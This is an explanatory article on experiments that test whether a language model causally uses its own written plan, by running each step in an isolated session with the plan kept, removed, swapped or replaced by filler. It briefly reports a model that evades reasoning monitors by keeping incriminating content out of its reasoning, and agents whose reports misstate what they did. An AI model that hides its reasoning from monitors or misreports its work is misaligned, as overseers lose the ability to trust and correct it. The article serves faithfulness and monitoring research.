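# Testing whether a language model uses its stated plan by running the steps in separate sessions

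## What does it mean for a model to use its own plan?

A large language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. On a long task, it often writes a plan before doing the work, but the plan may not cause what follows, even though readers naturally assume it does. One way to test this is to have the model write the plan in one run and carry out each step in a separate run, where it receives only the text an experimenter passes on.

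Suppose a user asks a model for a murder mystery in eight chapters, set in a ski hotel, with an outline first. In the outline, a body turns up in the sauna in chapter one, suspicion falls on the victim's business partner in chapter four, and the hotel doctor is revealed as the killer in chapter seven. The model then writes chapters that match the outline. Researchers use a similar process. The prompt template in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) has the model write one sentence of plot for each of ten chapters, then a list of characters, then the chapters in turn. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) calls the general approach "Plan-and-Write", attributes it to most systems that aim at coherent long narratives, and describes the writing as guided by the outline. Designers intend the outline to guide the writing, but at least two other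 accounts would explain the match between outline and chapters equally well.

If the outline guided the chapters, the line about the doctor, which was still in the model's context, made the model more likely to incriminate the doctor in chapter seven. A line about the cook instead would have made it more likely to incriminate the cook.

The plan and the actions could also match because both come from the same disposition, a tendency in the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) that the task triggers. For example, the model may have learned from so many mysteries with a murderous doctor that a ski hotel and a corpse are enough to make it choose the doctor as the murderer, whether it is writing an outline or a chapter. The doctor would then be the murderer in the chapters even without the outline.

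The story may also match the plan because each chapter followed from the one before. By the end of chapter six, the doctor has lied about his evening and a syringe is missing from his bag, so almost any continuation will unmask him. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) gives a probabilistic account of how this can happen. As a model writes, its own words make the context look more like text it has learned, which makes its predictions more certain and reinforces the course it started on. That account concerns plans in the model's internal activity rather than written outlines, so it supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how often the mechanism explains a match.

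A model may use its plan for some parts of a story and not others. The outline might determine what happens in chapter one, the model might add a false suspect in chapter four out of habit, and the accumulated clues might determine what happens in chapter seven.

### Agreement, dependence and honest reasons

The outline is a stated plan, which is a description the model writes of what it will do before doing it. Plan adherence is agreement between the model's actions and the plan, whatever the cause, and anyone can score it by comparing the outline with the chapters. Causal use means that if the plan had been different and all else the same, the model's actions would have changed as the plan directs.

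A little notation makes the gap visible. Write T for the task, H for everything the model has written between the plan and the present step, p for the original plan and p′ for an altered one, and let a and a′ be the actions that p and p′ call for. Adherence is high when P(a | T, p, H) is high. Causal use requires a comparison:

P(a′ | T, p′, H) > P(a′ | T, p, H)

In the story, p′ is the same outline with the cook in the doctor's place in chapter seven, and H is the original first six chapters, word for word. If the new chapter seven unmasks the cook, the outline influenced the chapter. If it unmasks the doctor again, either the original chapter matched its outline for some other reason, or the clues in H outweighed the new line. H is held fixed because a changed outline could otherwise change chapter one, which would then affect the later chapters even if none of them depended directly on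 the outline.

Suppose a model makes the doctor the culprit in 90 of 100 ski-hotel mysteries it writes without an outline. An outline that names the doctor will agree with the finished story about nine times in ten even if the model ignores it. A match on a detail the model rarely produces without an outline, such as a detective who is allergic to walnuts, is much harder to attribute to habit.

A book-writing system illustrates the difference between matching a plan and using it. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on roughly 6,000 public-domain books to write a "planning scaffold", which runs from a premise down to chapter and scene summaries, and then the book itself. They derived each training scaffold from the finished book, so it contained real information about the text, and a model that learned to read it would predict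 the text better. This is a good reason to expect the plan to affect what the model writes, but it isn't proof. Zierstek and colleagues evaluate how well the model follows its scaffold, and they separately examine attention patterns (which earlier words the network draws on as it writes) and internal features to find out whether it uses the scaffold as they intended. Attention patterns are more direct evidence of use than an agreement score, but they don't show whether a different scaffold would have produced a different chapter.

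Faithfulness is a wider notion, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require stated reasoning to be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. Their criterion for causal relevance is close to causal use: an assertion is irrelevant if it can be reversed without changing the answer. They describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without correcting itself, so the later step did not use the result written in the earlier one.

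Completeness further requires that the reasoning disclose every relevant cause. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that includes a wrong total for the perimeter; the model may copy that total without mentioning where it came from. A plan can be incomplete in this way even when the model uses it. Suppose the user complained in the request about a doctor who had misdiagnosed him, and the outline makes the story's doctor the killer "for dramatic irony". Every chapter may depend on that outline even though the stated reason for the choice is false. A test of plan use therefore covers only one part of faithfulness.

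The distinction matters in practice because people and programs now act on stated plans. *PromptMN* (2026), a convention for writing prompts, includes a command that makes an agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) present its plan before acting. Adherence from any source is enough for someone who only wants to forecast what the agent will do, but someone who strikes out step three and approves the rest is counting on causal use. Developers also run automated monitors over reasoning and actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says effective monitoring depends on "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has not settled how far developers can safely rely on this. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, it reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous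 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company found Astra better aligned overall. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

### What a session is, and what it carries

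To change the outline and keep everything else the same, an experimenter has to control what the model reads, and can do this by using separate sessions. A session is one run of a model on one context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next word. Nothing carries over to another session except text or stored data that someone passes on. The trace is all the text the model produces in one session, including its reasoning, plan and actions. The model would normally write the mystery in a single session, so when it starts chapter seven, its context holds the request, the outline and the first six chapters.

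Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens at each step. The software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's fixed weights turn those tokens into a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores become probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, often by a random draw, and the chosen token joins the context for the next round. In slightly simplified form, the output of one call is

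Y = D(P_θ(· | c), R)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the context, D for the decoder and R for the state of the random number generator. Fix all of these, along with the numerical details of the machine, and the output is fixed too. The formula has no term for which session the model is in, or for who wrote the text in c. A fresh session that receives the same outline and the same six chapters computes the same probabilities for the next word as the session that wrote them.

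One objection is that the session that wrote the outline might hold an unwritten choice about the doctor in its key-value cache, which a new session would lack. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains, each layer of the network computes "keys" and "values" from its internal state at every token, and the software stores them to avoid recomputing them.

In a standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, the cache is a function of the text and holds no additional information. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and then again without it, reprocessing the whole sequence at every step and always taking the top-scoring token. All six models produced identical output both ways, but more slowly without the cache. In another experiment, they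 took the internal state of a model reading a question about the capital of Australia and transplanted it into a run on a question about the language of France. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer received the transplant, because it had no other memory that could override the transplanted state.

Qasim and colleagues tested small models with short outputs, and did not check larger models or mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only some of their components. The argument from the architecture applies more widely than the experiment does. They also found an exception in Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text. Recomputing without the cache cut the model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark from 49.2% to 25.0%, roughly the level of guessing, because the simple recomputation handled positions and masking incorrectly.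 An ordinary fresh session should avoid this problem, because it runs the model's normal code and builds its own cache as it reads.

So if the first session formed an unwritten intention about the doctor while it wrote the outline, a second session that reads the same tokens will form it too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the related point that, during long reasoning, a transformer can pass results from later layers back to earlier layers only through the text it writes.

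The same prompt can yield different text depending on which other requests the server processes alongside it, even when the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding in addition, which depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit decides between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such differences across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One changed token can change the rest of a chapter. When tokens are drawn at random, two sessions will write different chapters anyway, and so would the original session if someone rewound it and ran it again. The probabilities behind the draws stay the same, up to rounding, but an experimenter has to compare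 many runs to see this.

The other qualification is that two calls are made under the "same" conditions only if their full context matches. Hydari and Iqbal say this context can include system instructions, retrieved documents, tool definitions and earlier tool outputs as well as the visible conversation. A chat product that saves notes about its user and loads them into the next conversation passes stored data between sessions, so an experimenter who overlooks the notes has not kept the sessions separate.

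Some story systems already rely on this property. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), a planner writes the outline, each chapter then has its own tool-use conversation, and the software saves the story's state after every chapter so that an interrupted run can resume. The system is designed to produce long stories and does not test whether the model uses the outline.

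Opening a new session therefore changes nothing by itself. A new session given the request, the outline and the six chapters will write chapter seven from the same probabilities as the old session would have, so the result is not evidence of whether the model uses the plan. The test depends on which text the experimenter leaves out or replaces. Leaving out the outline shows what the model writes by default, and leaving out the earlier chapters prevents it from simply continuing them. Replacing the outline with one that names the cook directly tests whether the outline causally affects what the model writes.

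## How is a plan written in one session and carried out in others?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the separate-session test in full. The procedure described here combines parts that researchers have used in different studies, but nobody has published evidence that the parts work together.

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers gave agents in simulated customer-service and office tasks one of two plans, or no plan. The two plans differed only in a passage about which piece of information to look up first. Every run started afresh, and the researchers recorded what the agent looked up. However, they prepared the plans in advance as matched pairs, so the agent didn't write a plan for its own task. The plan also stayed in the agent's context throughout, and most of the measurements cover only a single choice.

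### From a task to a set of predictions

The experimenter needs a task whose steps leave the model real choices. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution fixes every move, so a model that finds it will make the same moves with or without a plan. A mystery story set in a ski hotel is more suitable because any of a dozen characters could be the killer, and a model writing without the plan might not choose the one the plan names.

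Tasks that involve tools often give an agent fewer choices than they seem to. Li and colleagues needed tasks with a point where the agent could usefully do either of two lookups first, without changing any records. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel applications, 19 of 20 travel tasks qualified, but only 4 of 40 workspace tasks and 2 of 16 banking tasks did. In some rejected tasks, one lookup depended on the other, and in others a single lookup supplied all the information.

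The division into steps should come from the task. If the user asks for eight chapters, the experimenter can tell any session to write chapter seven. If the steps are defined only in the plan, the experimenter can't assign one without revealing part of the plan.

The model then writes its plan in the declaring session, and the experimenter saves it. If the model has tools, it should not be able to change anything while planning, because it might start the work and leave results for later sessions to find. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a suitable mode in Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model inspects a folder and proposes a next step without modifying it.

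From then on, the plan must not change. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, stores its plan on disk once a human engineer has approved it and rebuilds the model's context at each step. It also lets the engineer revise the plan if the approach fails. Such revisions are sensible in engineering but would invalidate the test, because a plan that someone adjusts to fit the results will match them whether or not it influenced them.

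Before any step runs, the experimenter turns the plan into predictions that a stranger could check. "The business partner lies about the sauna key in chapter four" is much better than "Build suspense in chapter four", which almost any chapter would satisfy. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the same approach to single actions. The agent predicts what a change will accomplish before it gathers new evidence, so the evidence can't shape the prediction.

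The experimenter also has to decide how closely the actions must match the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a verifier that requires all the checkable units of a plan to occur in the declared order but allows other actions in between. In one household task, the plan is to carry two pillows to a sofa one at a time. The agent reaches for the second pillow too early and checks its inventory along the way, and the verifier allows both actions.

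An overall adherence score is too coarse for this test because it mixes content that only the plan would produce with content that the premise would have produced anyway. Zierstek and colleagues, for example, compared each chapter from their book-writing system, which derives chapters from a scaffold, with its plan. Chapter one matched best, at 73.1%, but a score like this includes both kinds of content. The experimenter should separately count the planned details that the model rarely writes without the plan, such as a detective's walnut allergy.

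### Fresh sessions and blind scoring

Each step is carried out alone in a fresh session, called an executing session. The simplest way to open one is to send a separate request through a programming interface. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, used this method to put 60 economics problems to 38 models, in four versions and five times each. Each request contained one user message, with no system message and no tools. The interface stored no conversation between requests.

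Akimitsu also checked whether the models behaved as documented. xAI documents web search as on by default for its Grok models, which would have let in text from outside the prompt. Akimitsu sent three test requests about current events through the same gateway as the experiment, and all three returned the reply specified for a model without live data. Researchers should report this part of the set-up, since readers can't work it out from the results. The reporting checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes whether the models ran in an ongoing chat or in separate calls.

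The scorer shouldn't know which text the session received, because a scorer who expects the cook to be guilty may read an ambiguous glance as a clue. Li and colleagues hid the plan, the condition and the model's identity from the AI reviewer that checked their runs for rule violations. For the mystery, the scorer can answer a neutral question, such as "Who does this chapter expose?", and a program can compare the answer with every plan in the experiment.

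A model can do the scoring in its own fresh session. Akimitsu had a second model regrade some of the answers, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of them. But those problems had verified answers, and two judges would probably agree less often about whom a chapter incriminates.

Each condition also needs repeated runs. When Li and colleagues ran the same plan twice on the same task, the outcomes differed in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, the domain and the plan. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) takes eight samples per condition for each situation it tests.

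### What the executing sessions receive

An arm is one experimental condition. Every executing session gets the task and an instruction such as "write chapter seven", and the arms differ in what other text the session gets.

| Arm | What the session also receives | Explanation the arm helps to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | The full outline | The earlier chapters carried the story to its ending |
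| Own step only | The outline's entry for this chapter | The session worked this chapter out from the rest of the outline |
| No plan | Nothing from the outline | The model would have written this anyway |
| Swapped plan | An outline that differs from the one the model wrote | Any sensible outline would have led to the same chapter |
| Paraphrased plan | The same outline in different words | The match depends on particular phrases |
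| Length-matched filler | Irrelevant text as long as the outline | Extra text changed the output, whatever it said |
| Single session | The outline and all earlier chapters, as in ordinary use | None: this is the behaviour to explain |

The no-plan arm shows how much agreement a shared disposition can produce without the plan. That amount can be large. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that coding agents still went through phases of a standard plan when nobody had given them one.

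Comparing runs with and without a plan can understate how much the model uses the plan. In the retail tasks that Li and colleagues gave to the model gpt-5.6-luna, it looked up one particular item first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put that item first, and in 84.9% of runs without a plan. When the plan put the other item first, the figure dropped to 0.3%. The model was following the plan closely, but removing the plan changed little because the model usually chose the order in the original plan anyway.

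The model's usual choice also depended on the order of lists in the task text. In a separate set of retail tasks, the researchers reversed a list of customer orders, and the share of runs without a plan that began by opening a given order fell from 96.7% to zero, because the model had been opening whichever order was listed first. The task text therefore has to be identical in every arm, including the order of its lists.

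In the swapped-plan arm, the smallest change is the easiest to interpret. Li and colleagues changed one continuous passage and kept the rest of the plan. For example, a hotel search began with prices instead of ratings. In the mystery outline, the cook replaces the doctor in the chapter seven entry. Taking a whole outline from another run is easier and guarantees natural text, but the two outlines will differ in many ways, and the experimenter won't know which difference mattered.

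It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would count as evidence that the model uses its plan. *Parallel Decoder Transformer* (2025), which proposes a model that writes several streams of text under a shared internal plan, sets such a threshold for a plan swap. The outputs must score at least 30 percentage points higher against the plan's new positions than against the old ones.

Filler text to compare with a plan is hard to design. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared prewritten plans for retail tasks with shuffled words from the shop's policy, matched to the plan in word count and placed inside the same tags. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plans raised task success by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. Task success with the filler differed from success with no added text by 1.9 points, with an interval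 that includes zero.

This is reasonable evidence that the content of the plans affected task success, but it doesn't show whether the agents followed them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, shuffled words match a plan's length and packaging but lack its readability and structure. For the mystery, a coherent outline of an unrelated cookery book would be a better control. It would still need checking, since a chapter about knives might suggest the cook as the culprit.

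The whole-plan and own-step arms can give different results even when the model uses the plan in both. *DOC* (2022), a story-writing system, previews only the next outline item because an earlier system wrote future events too soon when it received later plot points. A session that reads the full outline might expose the doctor in chapter five and so fail the prediction for chapter seven, even though the outline caused the exposure. A session that reads only its own entry avoids that mistake but can't plant clues for an ending it hasn't read. *ChronoDossier* (2026), which generates long fictional biographies, makes a similar comparison by giving its section writers either all of the source material or only the fields for their own section.

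The ordinary single session serves as the reference. *DCAS* (2026) uses one in its "self-plan" condition, where a coding model writes a repair plan of at most eight steps in one turn and carries it out in the next. The experimenter needs this arm to tell whether the model's behavior in the isolated sessions resembles its behavior in normal use.

### Which causal paths isolation cuts

The reasoning behind the arms is easier to follow as a graph with one point for the model's weights, one for the task, one for the outline and one for each of the eight chapters. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can affect the second.

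The weights and the task each have an arrow to the outline and to every chapter. In a single session, the outline also has an arrow to every chapter, and each chapter has an arrow to every later one. Chance also affects the outline and every chapter.

A single session has all of these arrows, so observing it can't show whether a match in chapter seven came from the outline directly, from the outline through the earlier chapters, or from the weights and the task.

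Running each chapter in its own session removes the arrows between chapters, except where the experimenter passes text along. The no-plan arm also removes the arrows from the outline to the chapters. The weights and the task still affect everything, so any systematic agreement that remains should come from them. The whole-plan arm restores the direct arrow from the outline to chapter seven, but not the route through the earlier chapters.

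Every session runs the same model, so no arm of the experiment removes the influence of the weights. The swapped-plan arm works around this by having the experimenter choose the cook's place in the outline, so that it doesn't come from the weights or the task.

### When step five needs the result of step four

Steps often depend on earlier ones. Chapter seven of a mystery has to be about the same victim as chapter six, and a step that tests code needs the code from an earlier step. The experimenter then has to pass on earlier results, which may reveal the plan. A model in the no-plan arm that reads six chapters of clues against the doctor can work out the ending without reading the outline.

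One solution is to have the model write the earlier chapters separately in each arm. The outline then has no influence on any text in the no-plan arm, so the earlier chapters there can't reveal it. The disadvantage is that by chapter seven the arms are in the middle of different stories.

The alternative is to give every arm the same earlier chapters, which makes the comparison fairer. But if those chapters come from a run that had the outline, they carry its influence into the no-plan arm. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, ran into this problem when they replayed an agent's recorded history with the plan removed. The agent had written its later responses while it could see the plan, so they could repeat parts of it. In one older set of runs, the agent had stated its plan and taken its first action in the same response, so the supposedly plan-free history contained the plan by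 the second measurement. They excluded those runs from their evidence.

The shared chapters should therefore come from a run without an outline, or at least leave both endings possible. If the first six chapters make the doctor and the cook equally suspicious, either version of chapter seven can follow them.

The experimenter also has to choose how much to pass to each session. Passing nothing is the cleanest option, but it only works when the steps can stand alone, as in a collection of eight short stories. If the steps were chapters of a single mystery, the session writing chapter seven would have to invent its own victim.

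A minimal state contains only the facts needed for the next step. Pushkin and Abbe (2026), in *LEAD*, used minimal states to solve puzzles. They gave each model call the rules, a solution strategy and the current position, and asked for one move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the position contains everything the next move depends on. However, if a call receives a wrong position, it has no history to help correct the error. Because Pushkin and Abbe gave the strategy to every call, their experiment doesn't test whether a model uses its plan.

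The minimal state of a story is less obvious. "A syringe is missing from the doctor's bag" is both a fact and a clue. The experimenter can limit how much the state reveals about the plan by fixing a form before the model writes its outline, with fields for who is alive and where each guest is but none for who looks suspicious. A session that hasn't read the outline should fill in the form.

A full summary preserves the most continuity but isolates the sessions least. *RunAgent* (2026), a system for executing written plans, keeps short summaries of what each step produced and uses them to check later steps. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* goes further by including the whole outline and the saved state of the story in each chapter's prompt, and by giving the model a tool that returns any earlier chapter in full. This helps when writing a long book, but a no-plan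 arm would have to remove the outline and the tool.

Summaries may also describe what the model planned instead of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps. Where they departed from the plan, their reports implied an order of events closer to the plan than to what they had done. If a session has read the outline, its summary of its chapter could pass on a planned scene that the chapter doesn't contain.

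For most tasks, passing only the minimal state between steps seems like the best compromise. An experimenter with enough resources could also run a version that passes full summaries, to see how much the results depend on what is passed.

### How the plan can leak

Opening a new chat window doesn't guarantee a new context. *Homebot* (2026), a home assistant, saves the messages in each chat to files and uses them to interpret later requests in the same chat, although it gives every new voice activation a separate session. Some products are designed to carry plans across sessions. According to ContextStream's *Writing things down*, a user can save a plan today and find it in a fresh session tomorrow. The experimenter should turn off such features or use a programming interface that lacks them.

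Files and tools can carry the plan as well. If the declaring session saves its outline in a folder that the executing sessions can read, those in the no-plan arm can read the plan too. A half-filled shopping basket or a search history can also reveal an intention. Each session should therefore start with a clean copy of the files and tools. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a framework for running agents that keeps the planner's notes and earlier versions of the plan in a store that the executing steps can't access. The same separation would suit an experiment.

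Encrypted reasoning is a less visible risk. Some of the archived customer dialogues that Li and colleagues used contained encrypted records of earlier model reasoning, which the researchers kept identical in every condition. In a test with separate sessions, such a record from the declaring session might hold the whole plan in a form the experimenter can't inspect, so it is safer to leave it out.

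The instructions for each step can reveal the plan. "Now reveal the killer" discloses the purpose of chapter seven, and "continue as planned" encourages the model to guess what the plan was. "Step 7 of 8" reveals part of the plan if the model, rather than the user, chose the number of chapters. Li and colleagues used the same neutral instruction to continue in all conditions and added only the plan text. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar limit in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), where answering subquestions in separate contexts keeps out a bias in the original question only if the subquestions don't repeat it.

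### Checking for leaks

The experimenter can catch unforeseen leaks by checking the finished runs. If nothing leaked, the outputs of a run in the no-plan arm should agree with that run's own plan no more than with the plans from other runs of the same task.

All the runs share the same weights and the same task, so their plans differ only by chance. Without a leak, the chance events that put the cook in run 12's outline cannot affect run 12's chapters.

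Let Oₖ be the no-plan outputs of run k, Pⱼ the plan from run j, and s the agreement score. The leak measure is

L = average over k of [ s(Oₖ, Pₖ) − average over j ≠ k of s(Oₖ, Pⱼ) ]

Without a leak, L should be close to zero. To estimate how far L could be from zero by chance, the experimenter can randomly reassign the plans to the runs a few thousand times and recalculate L each time.

Suppose 70% of the outlines make the doctor the killer and 30% the cook, and the stories written without an outline split the same way. A story will agree with its own run's outline 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and with an outline from another run equally often. This 58% agreement comes from the model's habits, so it isn't evidence of a leak. If stories agreed with their own outlines 75% of the time and with the others 58% of the time, information about the outline would probably be reaching the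 sessions.

The check is more sensitive when the plans vary more. If every outline names the doctor, a run's own plan looks like all the others, and L stays at zero even if every session has read the outline. The experimenter can prevent this by adding an arbitrary detail to each saved outline, such as a different name for the hotel cat. If sessions in the no-plan arm produce the right name more often than chance, the name has almost certainly leaked to them.

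The check can also miss a leak between runs. If a memory feature stores the first run's outline and supplies it to every later run, the chapters from those later runs will match the first outline but not especially their own. The experimenter should also look for any single plan that matches the outputs of many runs unusually well.

A positive result can also come from differences between the companies that host the model. Akimitsu's gateway spreads requests over several hosts, and some hosts run models at reduced numerical precision, which can change the output. If one host served all the sessions of run 12 and another served all those of run 13, each run's plan and chapters could share the quirks of its host, and L would rise although no text had leaked. Using one host throughout, or at least recording which host answered each request, makes it possible to distinguish this effect from a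 leak.

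## What would each pattern of results show?

Because the model might have made the same choices without the plan, the test relies on two differences between arms.

The own-plan effect is the match rate when sessions receive the model's own plan, minus the match rate in the no-plan arm. The swapped-plan effect is the rate at which sessions follow a substituted plan, minus the rate at which no-plan sessions make the same choices anyway:

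own-plan effect = M(plan) − M(none)

swapped-plan effect = F(swap) − F(none)

M is how often the chapters agree with the plan the model wrote, and F is how often they agree with the substituted plan. The experimenter gets M(none) and F(none) from the same sessions by scoring their chapters once against each plan.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The task is to write a ski-hotel mystery in eight chapters, each set in the sauna, the kitchen, the cable car or the wine cellar. The model's outline assigns one of these settings to each chapter. When the executing sessions receive the outline, 94% of chapters use the assigned setting, compared with 40% without it. The own-plan effect is 94 − 40 = 54 percentage points.

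In the swapped-plan arm, the experimenter replaces each chapter's setting with one of the other three, picked at random with equal probability, and 90% of chapters use the replacement. The base rate comes from the no-plan arm, where 40% of chapters use the original setting and the remaining 60% use one of the other three. A replacement picked this way would match a no-plan chapter's setting 60 / 3 = 20% of the time on average, even if the model strongly prefers one of the three. The swapped-plan effect is therefore 90 − 20 = 70 points.

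The swapped-plan effect is 16 points larger than the own-plan effect, although the sessions followed both plans almost equally well. The model's own outline names settings the model tends to choose anyway, so its base rate is 20 points higher. The sessions followed the swapped plan slightly less often, which narrows the gap between the effects by 4 points. The own-plan effect could have been at most 60 points and the swapped-plan effect at most 80, so they reached 90% and 87.5% of their maximums.

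A stronger habit would widen the gap between the two effects. If no-plan sessions matched the outline 88% of the time, the own-plan effect would be only 6 points, while the base rate for the swapped plan would fall to 4% and its effect would rise to 86 points. Anyone who ran only the own-plan comparison might conclude that the model barely uses its plan.

Li and colleagues call this mistake the "default trap". The retail results for gpt-5.6-luna are a real example, where adding a plan that matched the model's usual first lookup changed little, but adding the opposite plan raised the rate of the other lookup by 91.4 points. In the tasks with the reversed list, the first kind of effect rose from 3.3 to 100 points and the second fell from 100 to zero, while the effect of switching between the plans stayed at 100 points. An own-plan effect therefore depends partly on what the model does by default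 with a particular prompt.

The same researchers give an identity that links these comparisons. In the mystery, the original setting appears in 94% of chapters written from the model's own outline. It appears in at most 10% of chapters written from the swapped outline, because 90% of those use the replacement. Switching outlines therefore changes the rate by at least 84 points. With no plan the rate is 40%, so adding the model's own outline raises it by 54 points, and adding the swapped outline lowers it by at least 30. The identity is only arithmetic, and Li and colleagues say it does not show whether a model uses a plan internally.

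Any chapters that use none of the four settings should stay in the total. In the airline tasks, gpt-5.4-mini failed to make exactly one of the two intended lookups in 28.6% of runs without a plan, but in only 5.4% of runs with the second plan. That difference accounts for about 23 points of the plan's 92-point effect. In the mystery, an outline could similarly raise the match rate by keeping the model from setting chapters on the ski slope. The base rate of 20% would then be too high, and the experimenter should measure it from the no-plan chapters instead.

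### Stories, not chapters, are the unit

Suppose the experiment has 100 stories, and so 800 chapters in each arm. Treating these as 800 independent results would make the estimates look more precise than they are, because the chapters of one story share an outline. If that outline is full of the model's favourite settings, most of the story's no-plan chapters will match it, whereas few would match an unusual outline.

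*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With eight chapters per story and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the 800 chapters give about as much information as 258 independent ones. The 95% interval around the 40% match rate widens from roughly ±3.4 points to ±6.0.

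The simplest remedy is to calculate both effects separately for each story and then analyse the 100 story-level results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a more general remedy, a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results within a group are. If all the chapters of a story always matched or failed together, each story would count as one observation.

A third option is to resample. The experimenter draws 100 stories at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, recalculates both effects, and does this several thousand times to see how much they vary. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups in this way. All of a story's arms should be kept together in each draw, since both effects use the same no-plan sessions. Li and colleagues' 96 retail tasks involved only 44 customers, so they likewise resampled customers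 together with all their tasks, conditions and repeats. They obtained an interval of 82.7 to 97.5 points around an effect of 90.6.

These methods need a reasonable number of stories. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups produced intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes. A pilot of a dozen stories can reveal a very large effect but can't measure it precisely. If all 100 stories come from the same ski-hotel prompt, the results apply only to that prompt. A claim about mysteries in general needs many premises, and the premise then becomes the unit of analysis.

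### What a high match without the plan means

If chapters in the no-plan arm agree with the outline more often than chance would explain, and the checks for leaks find nothing, the agreement is evidence of a shared disposition rather than plan use, because those sessions had no plan.

The no-plan result alone doesn't show that the model ignores plans, as the retail results for gpt-5.6-luna make clear. The no-plan arm measures what the model tends to do without a plan, and only the swapped-plan arm shows whether a plan can override that tendency.

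Such dispositions can be strong. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Each model answered each question 50 times, with no shared context or memory. Two answers from the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. The rate ranged from 27% to 92% across models. When asked for a colour, the models chose blue 77.5% of the time.

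Those answers were only a word or two long, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models also repeat themselves across separate responses to open-ended requests. An outline and a chapter written in separate sessions could easily both include the cable car for the same reason.

Ballestero and colleagues also compared answers from different models, which agreed 37% of the time. Much of the agreement is therefore common to different models. An experimenter could measure this overlap between models by having a second model write chapters without the outline. If those chapters match the first model's outline nearly as often as the first model's own no-plan chapters do, the premise probably suggests those settings to language models in general.

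### A plan that no single session can guess

A better task would make the shared disposition work against the plan. Suppose the hotel has six chalets, each described by a different session, and each door must be a different colour from a list of six. The declaring session assigns a colour to each chalet. In the no-plan arm, each executing session chooses a colour without knowing the others' choices.

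If every session chooses evenly and independently, the first can pick anything, the second has a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding the first, the third has a 4 in 6 chance of avoiding both, and so on. The chance that all six differ is

5/6 × 4/6 × 3/6 × 2/6 × 1/6 = 6!/6⁶ = 720/46,656 ≈ 1.5%

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that this is also the highest chance possible when sessions draw independently from one shared distribution. Any preference for one colour makes it more likely that sessions will pick the same colour. If blue had a probability of 77.5% and the other five colours shared the rest equally, all six sessions would differ in about one run in 10,000.

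Telling the sessions to choose differently doesn't remove the limit. Ballestero and colleagues told models that they would earn a reward only if their answer differed from another model's, but two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Many copies avoided blue and chose teal instead. The instruction changes which colours are likely, but sessions with the same prompt still draw from the same distribution.

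If the sessions receive the plan and each independently follows it 94% of the time, all six will follow it in about 69% of runs (0.94⁶). A rise from 1.5% to 69% would be very hard to attribute to habit. Scoring each run as a single success or failure also avoids counting related chapters as independent.

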